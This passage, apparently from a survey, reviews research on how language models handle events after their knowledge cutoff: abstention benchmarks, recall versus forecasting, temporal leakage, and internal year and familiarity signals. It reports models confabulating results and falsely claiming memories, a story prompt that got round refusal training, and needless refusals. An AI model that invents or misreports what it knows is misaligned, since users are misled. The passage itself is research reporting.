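None of these tests can establish exactly which facts a model has learned. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* solves this problem by inventing the facts. Its fictional world covers 2030 to 2035 and includes a complete 2034 World Cup, a British general election, storms, earthquakes and an economic crisis. Language models drafted the events, and people spent about 350 hours on the work, including checks that tournament brackets made sense and that no two disasters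 struck the same place at once. The fictional world keeps real facts that are already settled, such as the venue of a scheduled tournament.

The researchers taught models some of these invented events and then asked 258 questions that the models had no basis for answering. Some questions were about other invented events, dated either between 2030 and 2035 or after 2035. Others were about details that were not in any training text, such as the exact temperature during a hurricane.

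In this world, an answer about an event the model was never taught can't be a faint memory, and it can't be a lucky guess, because the event has no true outcome. Researchers can also measure the opposite mistake of declining to answer about an event the model did learn. With real news, they would struggle to tell whether the model had learned about the event. They can ask about two events from the same month, only one of which the model was taught, so that the model can't succeed by using the date alone. When the real date reaches the dates in this world, they can shift all of its events later and test newer models on it.

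The table shows how often models declined to answer the 258 questions. The models in the middle column learned 542 invented facts from training data that also included examples of declining. Those in the last column were also trained on general examples of good answers.

| Model | Before training | After learning the events | With general examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 69% | 83% |
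| Olmo 3 7B | 77% | 63% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67% | 72% | 75% |

Before training, the models failed to abstain on 19%, 23% and 33% of the questions. These figures are upper limits on the rate of fabrication, because a reply that doesn't abstain might still be hedged.

The examples of declining were essential. In a smaller experiment with 150 facts, Llama 3.1 8B abstained 83% of the time before training, but only 1% of the time after learning the events solely from invented news articles. It had apparently learned to write about the 2030s like a reporter, even about events it had read nothing about. In another experiment, raising the share of examples of declining from 10% to 50% of the training data increased abstention by nearly 53% and reduced accuracy on the taught events by only 6.2%.

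The December 2035 cutoff appears in the examples that teach a model to decline. It makes no difference to a model without this training, for which all the events lie in the future. The abstention rates also combine questions about events before and after the cutoff with the questions about excessive detail, so they don't show whether a trained model invents more about an unfamiliar event in 2034 than about one in 2037. The invented world is well suited to that comparison, which would come closest to the difference between questions about last month and questions about 2040.

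### Comparison with tests on real news

Two of these models also took the news test by Pęzik and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B declined 81% of the questions about real events after its knowledge cutoff, the same share as for the invented future. Gemma 3 4B declined 67% of the questions about the invented future but only 13% of those about real news, even though the prompt in the news test made it easy to decline. How often a model declines questions about the 2030s is therefore a poor predictor of how often it declines questions about recent events. Gemma may have declined more questions about the invented future because they named future years, but the tests also differ in their prompts and subjects. To isolate the effect of the date, researchers would have to ask the same model about similar events last month, next month and in 2040.

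The two kinds of test give more consistent results on the effects of training. Llama's fall from 83% to 1% after reading invented articles resembles the change in PLLuM, the Polish model that answered much more readily after further training on text. Reasoning models also abstained less in both settings. DeepSeek-R1 declined far fewer news questions than DeepSeek-V3, and the version of Llama trained on R1's output abstained less than the original on AbstentionBench. Larger models were not reliably more cautious in either setting.

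The cautious models did worse when nothing in a question suggested that the answer might be beyond their knowledge. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 declined at least 95% of the news questions about events after their cutoffs, but on Ren and colleagues' knowledge questions they labeled only about half to 72% of their failures as their own. News questions often contain a date or a recent name that a model can recognize as later than its cutoff. Questions about an old edit to a Wikipedia page, or questions like "Who won the final?", lack these clues.

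## Forecasting experiments: predicting and recalling

The answer "Dunmere won" may be a model's attempt to recall the result or to forecast it, and the wording is the same either way. Tests that count refusals and wrong answers can't distinguish the two. Forecasting researchers can investigate further by asking a model about the same event twice, once to recall the outcome and once to predict it.

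### One event, two prompts

In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) built a forecasting test called Prophet Arena from questions on Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts on future events. A contract pays one dollar if the event happens, so a price of 80 cents implies a probability of about 80%. For one experiment, the researchers used 100 questions that had closed before October 2023, earlier than the knowledge cutoff of every model they tested.

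Under the recall prompt, a model had to state whether it recognized the event. If it did, it had to give at least two details that only memory could supply, such as a score or a venue. Otherwise, it had to estimate the probabilities by reasoning, without inventing anything. The prediction prompt didn't mention memory. It listed the same possible outcomes, and the model had to give a probability for each.

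The models' recall was most reliable for entertainment and least reliable for weather and politics. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, however, was right about every economics and politics event it claimed to recall. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed to recall events in every category, but nearly all their recollections of weather and politics were false. These two categories were full of questions about things few people would write about afterwards, such as the highest temperature in Miami on August 29, 2023, or President Biden's approval rating on August 30.

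GPT-5's perfect record may be based on only a few events, since the 100 questions covered several categories and it didn't claim to recall all of them. The prompt also listed the possible outcomes, so a model could falsely claim to remember an event and still pick the right outcome.

All the events came before the models' cutoffs, so the errors are false recall, not inventions about later events. Some may be garbled versions of training text. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly recalled that Olivia Rodrigo's "Vampire" had replaced a Morgan Wallen song at the top of the American singles chart. But the question was about July 13, 2023, and the model cited the chart dated July 15 as if the two dates were equivalent. It gave the song a probability of 100% and added figures for streams and sales.

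Still, the two weaker models described wrong outcomes as remembered, although the prompt gave them an easy way to say that they didn't recognize an event. A user who asks about a later event therefore can't take "I remember this" as evidence that the model has any record of it.

A model might also make the opposite mistake and give a cautious forecast for an event whose outcome it knows, because the prompt asked for a forecast. Yang and colleagues mention this as one explanation for wrong answers to the prediction prompt, but they don't report how often it happened. They could count the events for which a model recalled the right outcome under the recall prompt but gave it a middling probability under the prediction prompt. It is also unclear whether a model that gives the correct outcome a 95% probability under the prediction prompt remembered it or forecast it well.

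When the researchers added search results to the prediction prompt, answers about the past events that models recalled worst often became less accurate. Yang and colleagues suspect that the retrieved pages contained too many similar numbers and dates.

### False memories and poor forecasts

In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) used nearly the same two prompts to examine whether models that recall past events poorly also forecast poorly. Their questions came from Polymarket, another prediction market. The recall set had 1,300 yes-or-no markets that closed in 2023 or 2024, and the forecast set had 1,350 that were still open and due to close in September 2026 or later. They tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6.

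A recollection scored 0 if the outcome was wrong, 0.5 if the outcome was right but the supporting details contained clear errors, and 1 if both were right. Another model with access to web search checked the details. The researchers separately recorded how often a model reported no memory of the event, which ranged from 21% of markets for GPT-5.5 to 33% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

For each question, the researchers then found the ten past markets with the most similar wording. For example, they might match a question about an interest rate decision with earlier rate decisions. They calculated what share of the ten the model had recalled wrongly, partly correctly, fully correctly or not at all, and compared these shares with the model's Brier score on the question.

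Wrong recall of similar events was associated with the worst scores. Relative to partly correct recall, the coefficient was 0.20 for wrong recall and 0.07 for no recall. Having one more wrong memory among the ten, instead of a partly correct one, was therefore associated with a Brier score 0.02 worse on average, compared with 0.007 worse for one more event not recalled. Recalling the details correctly as well as the outcome made no detectable difference.

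The researchers conclude that a model that can identify gaps in its knowledge does better than one that confidently recalls events incorrectly. The comparison is less certain than the two coefficients suggest, because their 95% confidence intervals overlap (about 0.09 to 0.31 and just above 0 to 0.13).

Another problem is that the 0.20 coefficient probably describes how well models judged other past events, some of which they may have remembered, rather than how well they forecast. The paper describes the result as an effect on forecasts of events after the cutoff, but a Brier score requires a known outcome, which the open markets didn't have. This analysis also builds on the main one, which the appendix defines in terms of markets that had already closed.

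For the open markets, Bhaskara and colleagues measured how far each forecast was from the market price. On the same market, models that were better at recalling similar past events gave forecasts closer to the price. The researchers could no longer detect this relationship when they compared different markets within a subject, or when they used another common measure of the gap. Measuring against the market price also means that a model that disagreed with the market and later proved right would have counted as a poor forecaster.

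The study is observational, as its authors acknowledge. A model trained on more text about central banks might be better at both remembering past rate decisions and forecasting future ones, even if its memories played no part in the forecasts. To test for a causal effect, researchers could train different false memories into copies of one model and see whether the copies' forecasts differed.

The models' probabilities were usually close to 0% or 100% when they recalled an outcome correctly, and tended to be less extreme when they recalled it wrongly. A model could therefore claim to remember an event while giving a probability that showed some doubt, and a user who saw only the claim would miss that doubt.

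### Memory presented as a forecast

A confabulated answer presents a guess as knowledge, but models also make the reverse mistake. If someone asks a model to imagine that it is September 2022 and predict a share price one year later, it may present a price recalled from its training data as a prediction.

*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls this temporal leakage. In one of its tasks, models had to treat a past date as the present and predict the share prices of seven large technology companies a year later. The researchers counted a prediction as leaked if it came within 3% of the real price, and they left out prices that the model couldn't recall when asked directly. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o leaked 86.6% of the time. With an added instruction not to use later information, the rate fell to 7.2%.

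The instruction evidently changed GPT-4o's answers, but it didn't make its forecasts sensible. Liu and colleagues found that the average gap between the model's predictions and those of human analysts grew from 72 to 491 dollars, which was more than most of the shares cost. A model can avoid leakage by giving an absurd number, so a low leakage rate doesn't show that it reasoned from what was known at the time.

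Newer models still leak. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* uses an extended version of another ExAnte task, in which a model must pretend not to know the date of an unexpected event, such as a disaster. On average, GPT-5.4 gave the true date 22% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 21% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 42%. These figures depend heavily on the imposed date:

| Model | One day before the event | 14 days before | 30 days before |
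|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50% | 13% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 11% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% | 42% | 41% |

The paper attributes the higher rates at one day to difficulty distinguishing small differences in time. Some of these answers could also be guesses. If the imposed date is May 1 and the question asks when a ship ran aground, a model might guess that the accident is about to happen, answer May 2, and be right. Such guesses would be right much less often with a gap of 30 days. They can't easily explain Gemini's results, which hardly changed.

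The instruction "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" worked better than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and both worked better before the question than after it. A model that reliably followed the imposed date should perform equally well with all these versions.

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, improved compliance with an imposed cutoff by having the model write two short statements before answering, one restating the cutoff and the other recalling relevant facts with their dates. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on 900 historical events since 1201, all of which it could date correctly. The model had to answer whether each event had ever occurred, given a cutoff in the year of the event or up to nine years earlier. It kept to the cutoff 72.0% of the time with a basic instruction and 89.5% with the two added statements.

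The answer counted as correct was "No", which is right for someone living before the event. But the basic instruction is to forget what happened after a certain date, and "No" would be a false denial from an AI whose information really ended then. An exercise designed to keep a model in the past could therefore reward the kind of answer that developers want to prevent when the model talks about the present.

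### Separating recall from reasoning

Leakage is a particular problem in finance, where it can make forecasting methods look better on past data than they are. Economists call this lookahead bias.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) measures memory with a recall query that gives a model nothing to reason from. The query contains only a company's name, ticker symbol and a date, and asks whether the share price went up or down that day. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The researchers then add the probabilities the model assigns to "up" and "down". The total is near 1 when the model commits to a direction and near 0 when it declines to.

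On July 28, 2020, the American government announced a loan to Kodak to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and the share price roughly quadrupled the next day. Given only the company and the date, Llama 3.3 70B assigned "up" a probability of about 99.99%. If a researcher had shown it the headline and asked for a forecast, the answer would have been weak evidence of its ability to reason.

Gao and colleagues describe a contaminated forecast as the sum of an honest expectation and a leaked part:

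forecast = honest expectation + *γ* × *L* × surprise

Here the surprise is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted, *L* is the strength of the model's memory of that company and day, and *γ* is how much such memories affect its forecasts. Suppose the model would have forecast no change without any memory of the outcome, and the share price then rose 10%. If *L* is 0.8 and *γ* is 0.5, the model forecasts a rise of 4%. Its error is 6 percentage points instead of 10, so its squared error is 36% of what it would have been without the memory.

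The researchers can estimate *L* from the recall query but can't observe *γ*. They test for it by checking whether forecasts are more informative where memory is stronger:

outcome = *β*₁ × forecast + *β*₂ × *L* + *β*₃ × (*L* × forecast) + error

If memory affects the forecasts, *β*₃ should be positive, because the forecasts will track outcomes more closely on the days the model remembers. Otherwise, *β*₃ should be zero.

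Gao and colleagues applied the test to 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, which the model classified as good, neutral or bad for the share price. A one-step improvement, such as from neutral to good, was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. On days when the model's memory was one standard deviation stronger, this difference was 0.067 points larger, an increase of about a third. This suggests that some of the apparent forecasting skill was memory. However, heavily covered days may also have had clearer headlines, which would improve genuine forecasts on the same days.

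The extra effect disappeared for headlines from 2024, after Llama's cutoff. This is weak evidence, although the researchers treat it as confirmation. The model's answers contained almost no reported memories of that year, so *L* varied too little to estimate an effect well.

In the years before the cutoff, Llama gave "up" and "down" a combined probability of at least 95% in about 23% of queries, but in 7,806 queries about 2024, the combined probability never reached 0.01%. On this narrow kind of question, the model kept recall and guesswork apart almost perfectly. The prompt made that easier by asking only for what the model recalled, offering "unknown" as an answer and including a full date. A question about "yesterday's closing price" would be a harder test because it doesn't give the date.

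The query measures whether a model claims to remember, not whether the memory is right. For dates before the cutoff, certainty about "up" was associated with a next-day return only about 0.26 percentage points higher than with no preference, after adjusting for the overall market's movement. Individual shares often move by more than 1% in a day, so many of Llama's confident answers were probably wrong or reflected what the whole market did that day. Llama's claims to remember stopped at the right date, but its claims about earlier dates were often unreliable.

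### Forecasts written as stories

Pham and Cunningham's inflation experiment, in which ChatGPT declined to forecast inflation but supplied figures for a fictional speech, was part of a wider test. In the title of an earlier version of their 2024 paper, they credited ChatGPT with predicting the future through stories "set in the future about the past". They asked ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 about events in 2022. Both models had a stated cutoff of September 2021 at the time of the test.

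Pham and Cunningham tested two kinds of prompt on the 2022 Academy Awards, repeating each prompt 100 times. In the direct prompt, they listed the nominees and asked which was most likely to win. In the story prompt, they asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony on television and hears the presenter announce the winner. With the story prompt, ChatGPT-4 was much better at naming the winners of the acting awards, though it failed on Best Picture. For inflation and unemployment, they asked for scenes in which speakers looked back on the year's figures.

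They suggest that storytelling lets a model combine what it knows more freely than a direct question does. A simpler explanation is that the story prompt got around the model's training to decline such questions. If ChatGPT-4 often refused or hedged when asked directly, getting it to name anyone would raise its score, even if its underlying forecast was the same.

Another possibility is that the model recalled some of the winners from its training data. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, that data included a small amount of text from after September 2021. The fictional setting might then have led the model to give answers it didn't give when asked directly, in which case the experiment would show leakage rather than forecasting.

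The 100 repetitions also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If a model names Will Smith as Best Actor in all 100 stories, it has made only one correct prediction. Smith was the clear favorite before the ceremony, so even that prediction shows little skill. A fairer test would use hundreds of separate events that happened after the model's release, and compare the stories' predictions with both betting odds and the model's direct answers.

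Invented reports may still contain some information about what will happen. A model trained on data in which Dunmere is the stronger team should write more stories in which Dunmere wins, unless it tends to produce surprise endings. If Dunmere wins in 60 of 100 stories, a researcher could read that as a rough forecast of 60%. But someone who receives a single story sees only a 2–1 Dunmere win with a late goal, and can't tell that the choice of winner had some basis while the late goal had none.

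A confabulated match report can be informative in the same weak sense, but that doesn't excuse it, because a model can give the useful part, the probability, without inventing a match. Yang and colleagues found that asking for the probability directly also works better than collecting repeated answers. On 100 forecasting questions, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.165 when it stated probabilities. When they asked it for a yes or no ten times and used the share of yeses as the probability, its score worsened to 0.239, close to the 0.25 from always answering 50%. This may be partly because a model tends to repeat the likelier answer every time. Invented reports might vary more, but Yang and colleagues didn't test them.

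### How well models forecast later events

A labeled forecast is more useful than "I don't know" only if it has some accuracy. *Are LLMs Prescient?* examined how accuracy changes over time using Daily Oracle, a test made up of true-or-false and multiple-choice questions that a language model writes from each day's news. The tested models were less accurate on more recent events, and their accuracy kept falling after their cutoffs. The decline persisted even when the researchers gave the models older news articles.

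Two things probably contribute to this decline. A model can sometimes recall the answer for events before the cutoff, but not for events after it. Its general knowledge also goes out of date. Its information about which team was stronger in June may still be accurate in July, but by the following spring the players and the manager may have changed. A forecast made from memory should therefore be less confident the further the event is from the cutoff, which is difficult for a model that doesn't have today's date.

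Daily Oracle doesn't measure confabulation, because its questions ask for a choice among fixed answers.

Prophet Arena's main test asks for probabilities and uses only events that are still undecided when the models answer. This rules out both memory and leakage. The models receive recent news and current market prices. By October 11, 2025, Yang and colleagues had results for 1,367 events:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
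|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 0.165 |

Lower numbers are better in both columns. The calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. GPT-5 and the market were practically tied on the Brier score, and several models were better calibrated than the market. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than a forecaster who answered 50% every time.

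A model can express uncertainty fairly well in one setting and claim false knowledge in another. Llama 4 Scout was a mediocre but reasonably calibrated forecaster when the prompt asked for probabilities about undecided events. When the prompt asked what it recalled about weather and politics, nearly everything it claimed was wrong. The questions and the available information also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt.

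The good scores also depended on outside information. Market prices alone helped nearly as much as prices and news together. Forecasts were worst when the researchers supplied neither, which is the situation of a chatbot without search.

Bhaskara and colleagues' open markets provide more recent evidence on models in that position, because the forecast prompt included no news or prices. The table shows the typical gap between forecast and market price, calculated as the square root of the average squared gap across eight subjects.

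| Model | Typical gap from the market price |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26 percentage points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27 percentage points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28 percentage points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28 percentage points |

GPT-5.5's small lead may not mean much, since it returned forecasts for only 1,104 markets, while the others returned about 1,310 each. The gaps were smallest for elections and largest for questions about companies. If the market gave an event a 50% chance, a model answering from memory might typically have given it about 25% or 75%. Some of those forecasts may prove better than the market's. The first markets in the set were due to close in September 2026, so researchers can begin to compare the forecasts with real outcomes.

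## Experiments on how models represent the present

A model can word a recollection and a forecast identically, so some researchers look for the difference inside the model. A model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, called an internal state, which it revises in a series of steps called layers. Researchers can read a state to see what information it contains, or change it and see whether the output changes. Changing a state gives stronger evidence, because a state can contain information that doesn't affect the answer.

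### Two ways to find a model's present year

Van Adrichem and colleagues give base models unfinished sentences, such as "In 2027 there", in what they call the associative test. They add up the model's probabilities for "was" and "were" as the next word, and separately those for "is", "are" and "will". The associative year is the first year for which the present and future forms are together more likely than the past forms. In their declarative test, they ask directly for the current year in ten wordings and average the answers.

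Of the 13 base models, four had an associative year that exactly matched the end of their training text, eight were one or two years early, and one was a year late. The average error was 0.85 years, or about 10 months, compared with 2.71 years for Cheng and colleagues' method, which looks for the version of Wikipedia that a model predicts best. Adding a month to the opening reduced the average error of the verb test only slightly, to 0.75 years. More than half of that error came from OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which placed the boundary in January 2029, five years late. The other twelve models were off by less than five months on average.

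The boundary seems to come from ordinary writing habits. People use the past tense for years that are over, and text collected up to 2023 contains few sentences that describe 2025 in the past tense. The researchers counted how often each year appeared with each tense in samples from both stages of OLMo2's training text. Based on these counts alone, the boundary would be 2017 or 2020 in the earlier stage, depending on the counting method, and 2023 or 2024 in the later one. The boundary in the two OLMo2 models also moved later, from 2021 and 2022 to 2023 and 2024. A model can therefore have this boundary without any information about today's date.

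The year that a model states when asked depends instead on the examples used in post-training. The base versions of OLMo2 gave their answers a probability of only about 6%, compared with 50% to 60% after the first step of post-training. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated that step for the smaller model without any examples that contained a number of 1000 or more. The model then consistently named 2021. Learning to follow instructions had made its answers consistent, but it needed examples with years in them to name 2023. When the researchers instead added 200 to the years in the examples, the model named 2223.

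### A signal for past and future years

To find out how OLMo2-7B chooses a tense, van Adrichem and colleagues swapped part of its internal state between two sentences. Suppose that the model continues "In 1960, there" with "was" and "In 2040, there" with "will". A training procedure searches for a single direction *d*, in the space of possible states, that carries this difference. If *a* is the amount of *d* in the 1960 state and *b* is the amount in the 2040 state, the altered 1960 state is

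new state = old state + (*b* − *a*) × *d*.

The rest of the state stays as it was. If *d* encodes the difference, the model should now continue the sentence about 1960 with "will".

The researchers found such a direction in layers 4 to 22, at the last token of the year. A randomly chosen direction gave the expected verb in only 14% of the test pairs, which equals the share of pairs in which both years called for the same tense. The search also failed in a copy of the model with random weights, so the direction reflects something the model learned.

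This signal marks a year as past or future, but it doesn't encode today's date. In the early layers it also responds to numbers that only look like years. The researchers could take the signal from the number 1789 in a sum, put it into a sentence about a year, and still get the expected tense more than 90% of the time. This transfer stopped working in later layers, where the signal seems to depend on the number being a date.

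Models may also encode when they learned something. *Fresh in memory* (2025) trained a model on six sets of facts, one after another. A simple classifier could then use the model's internal states to tell the subjects of the earliest set from those of the latest with over 90% accuracy, although neighboring sets were harder to separate. This information might help a model recognize its newest knowledge as new, but it can't help with the October final, because the model never learned anything about that match.

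### Why facts about events worked less well

The year signal is strongest on year tokens, and many questions about recent events don't mention a year. This may explain why the tense boundary disappeared when van Adrichem and colleagues named events instead of years. A model may not recall the event's date, which it needs to choose the right verb.

The researchers also tried to infer which year a model treats as the present from its answers to factual questions. They asked the two OLMo2 models for the most recent holder or host of 18 things, including the Summer Olympics, the Nobel Peace Prize and the British premiership. A model that names PyeongChang as the latest host of the Winter Olympics is answering as if the year were between 2018 and 2021.

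The base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for 4% of the prompts. They gave a real but older answer for 81% and an invalid one for 15%, and never declined. After the first step of post-training, the models declined to answer 54% of the questions, their share of current answers rose to 25%, and invalid answers fell to 5%. The years implied by their answers were still too scattered to show a single time that the models treated as the present.

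These same base models' choice of verbs had indicated a present of 2023 or 2024, but they evidently did not use that boundary to select the latest winner. Older winners appear in more text, which may have had more influence on the answers. The test also has practical limits, because people must grade every answer by hand and cannot write questions about the real winners of a future year such as 2050.

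### Telling a model today's date

A developer can put the date in the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the effect on a version of OLMo2-1B that they had trained with a system prompt giving the year. They set the current year in the prompt to each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the right year in 94.6% of cases, but its verb boundary matched that year in only 1.7%, or about six cases. The boundary always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so the prompt may have had little effect even in the cases that matched.

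Other models gave more mixed results. The table shows how often each measure exactly matched the year in the prompt.

| Model | Stated year | Verb boundary |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53% |

Editing OLMo2-1B's internal numbers showed more clearly that the two measures can change independently. One edit moved the verb boundary to 1988 and left the stated year at 2023. Another changed the stated year but left the verb boundary in place.

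A date in the prompt can still affect judgments that a model is explicitly asked to make. In *Temporal Understanding Under Deictic Frame of Reference*, Zhang and Rayz (2025) gave four models a passage containing dates, a "current time" such as 1905, and an event, and asked them to rate from 0 to 1 how close the event was to the present. Ratings were highest for events at the stated present and fell for earlier and later ones, although some became erratic for events more than 50 years away. A model could do this by comparing two dates in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that its verb boundary had moved.

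Moving the boundary might not prevent confabulation. To handle a question about the October final, a model needs the date of the match, today's date and its own cutoff. In the newest training text, today and the cutoff practically coincide, so one boundary can't separate a match that has not happened from one that happened after the text ended. If the cutoff is June and today is in December, a model with its boundary in June might wrongly say the October final has not been played, while moving the boundary to December might lead it to treat the final as over and invent a result. These are conjectures, because van Adrichem and colleagues did not measure invented results for events after the cutoff.

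### Familiar names and the default to decline

Other experiments test whether a model recognizes what a question is about. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied the Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an internal state into a small number of active features. They counted a player, film, song or city as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They found some features that were active almost only for known names and others that were active almost only for unknown ones. For example, an "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan" but not to the correct spelling.

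These features affect whether a model declines to answer. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B, the model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also declined to answer about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature led it to invent a fact about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The researchers had found the features in the base model, which suggests that post-training taught the model to decline based on a distinction it already made.

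Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, appears to decline to answer questions by default. Researchers found "can't answer" features that activate for any question in a chat. Other features, which activate for known names and answers, suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it had no record of such a person. For Michael Jordan, the "known" features suppressed the default and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers activated the "known" features while the model processed the question about Batkin, it named a seemingly random sport.

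The same mechanism may explain one of the model's errors. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. But the explanation is incomplete. The researchers often had to make large changes to see an effect, and strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

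Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) also used unfamiliar names in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*. They compared Qwen3-4B's internal states for 64 pairs of questions, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote an invented novel, *Starlight Reverie*. They used the average difference as a direction representing missing knowledge. Adding this direction in the middle layers made the model decline to answer more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. But adding it could also make the model decline questions it could answer. It also affected replies to ambiguous and harmful requests, so it partly represents a general tendency to decline.

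### A famous match with an unknown result

These findings suggest that if two famous clubs play a final after the cutoff, their names may activate the "known" features and suppress the model's default of declining to answer, even though the model has no record of the result. An invented novel would not have this effect, because its title is unfamiliar. None of the experiments above tests this hypothesis on events after the cutoff.

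Ferrando and colleagues came closest to testing events after the cutoff, using 283 songs released after August 2024, which they gave as the models' cutoff. The "unknown" feature was active for 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. The "known" feature was active for 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. The "unknown" feature may have missed the other titles because some reuse common phrases or older names. The songs tested how the models represent new names, so the results may not apply to new facts about familiar names, such as who won a cup final.

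*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) offers indirect support. It distinguishes false answers that draw on real knowledge of the subject from those that don't. Training models to decline worked much less well on questions that produced the first type, and the models still declined only 28% to 33% of them. A false match result for a famous club would probably be of the first type, since a model can include the club's real players and rivals.

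In the news test by Pęzik and colleagues, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 declined nearly all the questions about events after their knowledge cutoffs, although many of the stories must have involved familiar people and places. Familiarity therefore can't routinely override these models' tendency to decline.

To test the hypothesis, researchers could ask a model about matches between famous clubs and between obscure ones, played before and after the cutoff. If the hypothesis is right, the model should invent more results for the famous clubs' later matches, and suppressing the "known" features should make it decline more of those questions. The researchers would also have to count forecasts separately, because a model can make better-informed guesses about a club that appears often in its training data.

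### When a signal does not change the answer

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates confabulation, which it attributes to a missing or inaccessible memory, from "semantic illusion", in which a model gives a wrong answer although it has the fact. An invented October score could involve both, because the model lacks the score but may have a signal that October came after its training text ended and fail to use it.

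In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a comparable failure with unanswerable questions. They examined ten models just before the first token of a reply, comparing the score of the most likely token that could begin an answer with that of the most likely token that could begin a reply like "I don't know". For one unanswerable question, the answering token scored 3.25 higher, which made it about 26 times as probable as the declining one.

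On average, when one answerable and one unanswerable question were picked at random, this difference was higher for the answerable one 81% of the time. The models therefore contained information about which questions they could answer, but they still leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. The parts of the network that favor declining tend to act in later layers than those that favor answering, and are often too weak to outweigh them.

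When the researchers strengthened the parts of the models that promote declining to answer, unsupported answers fell from 30% to 20%, but needless refusals rose from 32% to 42%. A small separate network that took the relevant parts as input correctly determined whether to answer 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own tendencies, and reduced needless refusals to 13%.

Nguyen and colleagues explicitly exclude wrong answers to questions that have an answer, so their result doesn't cover wrong answers about who won the October final. It shows that models can fail to act on a signal, but doesn't establish that they fail to act on this particular signal.

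*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap between what researchers could read in a model and what it did. The researchers offered Qwen3-4B a choice between 20,000 dollars in six months and at least 100,000 dollars in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The model still chose the larger sum about half the time, although the researchers could read time horizons in its internal states. Attempts to change the model's preference worked poorly at the layer where a classifier read it best. Several leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95% of the time, so the failure may be less common in stronger models.

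Evidence from answers about later events is mixed. In the news test, gpt-oss-120b did not answer in line with the cutoff it gave, whereas Llama 3.3 70B almost never claimed to remember share prices from after its cutoff. Llama's answers alone don't show whether it used the date in the question or had no stored information about those days.

### An experiment to link the year signal to the answer

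Researchers could test the link directly by applying the swap from the verb test to questions. OLMo2-7B is a good candidate because its training text is public, so they can check which results the text contains. They would first have to confirm that the signal still controls tense in the post-trained version and in questions, since van Adrichem and colleagues found it in unfinished sentences. They would then ask that version about a yearly final, changing only the year.

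The clearest test would use a past final whose winner the model names correctly. The researchers would replace the signal for that year with the signal for a later one and leave the rest of the model's state unchanged. If the model then declined to answer or offered a forecast, the signal would be affecting whether it names a winner, because its record of the result would still be there. If the tense changed but the model still named the winner, the signal would be present without affecting whether it does so.

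They would also do the reverse, replacing the signal in a question about a final after the cutoff with the signal for a past year. If the model then invented more results, that would suggest that the original signal normally helps it to decline. As a control, they would swap in a random direction of the same size, since any large disturbance might change the reply. They could also remove the year and ask about "the latest final". With no year token to carry the signal, a model that relies on it to decline should invent more results.

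## What deployed chatbots have said about recent events

Since early 2023, journalists and users have recorded deployed chatbots reporting the result of a match that had not yet been played, or denying an event that had already happened. Such failures can come from a chatbot's search tool, or the program that decides when to use it, as well as from its language model.

### Matches reported before kickoff

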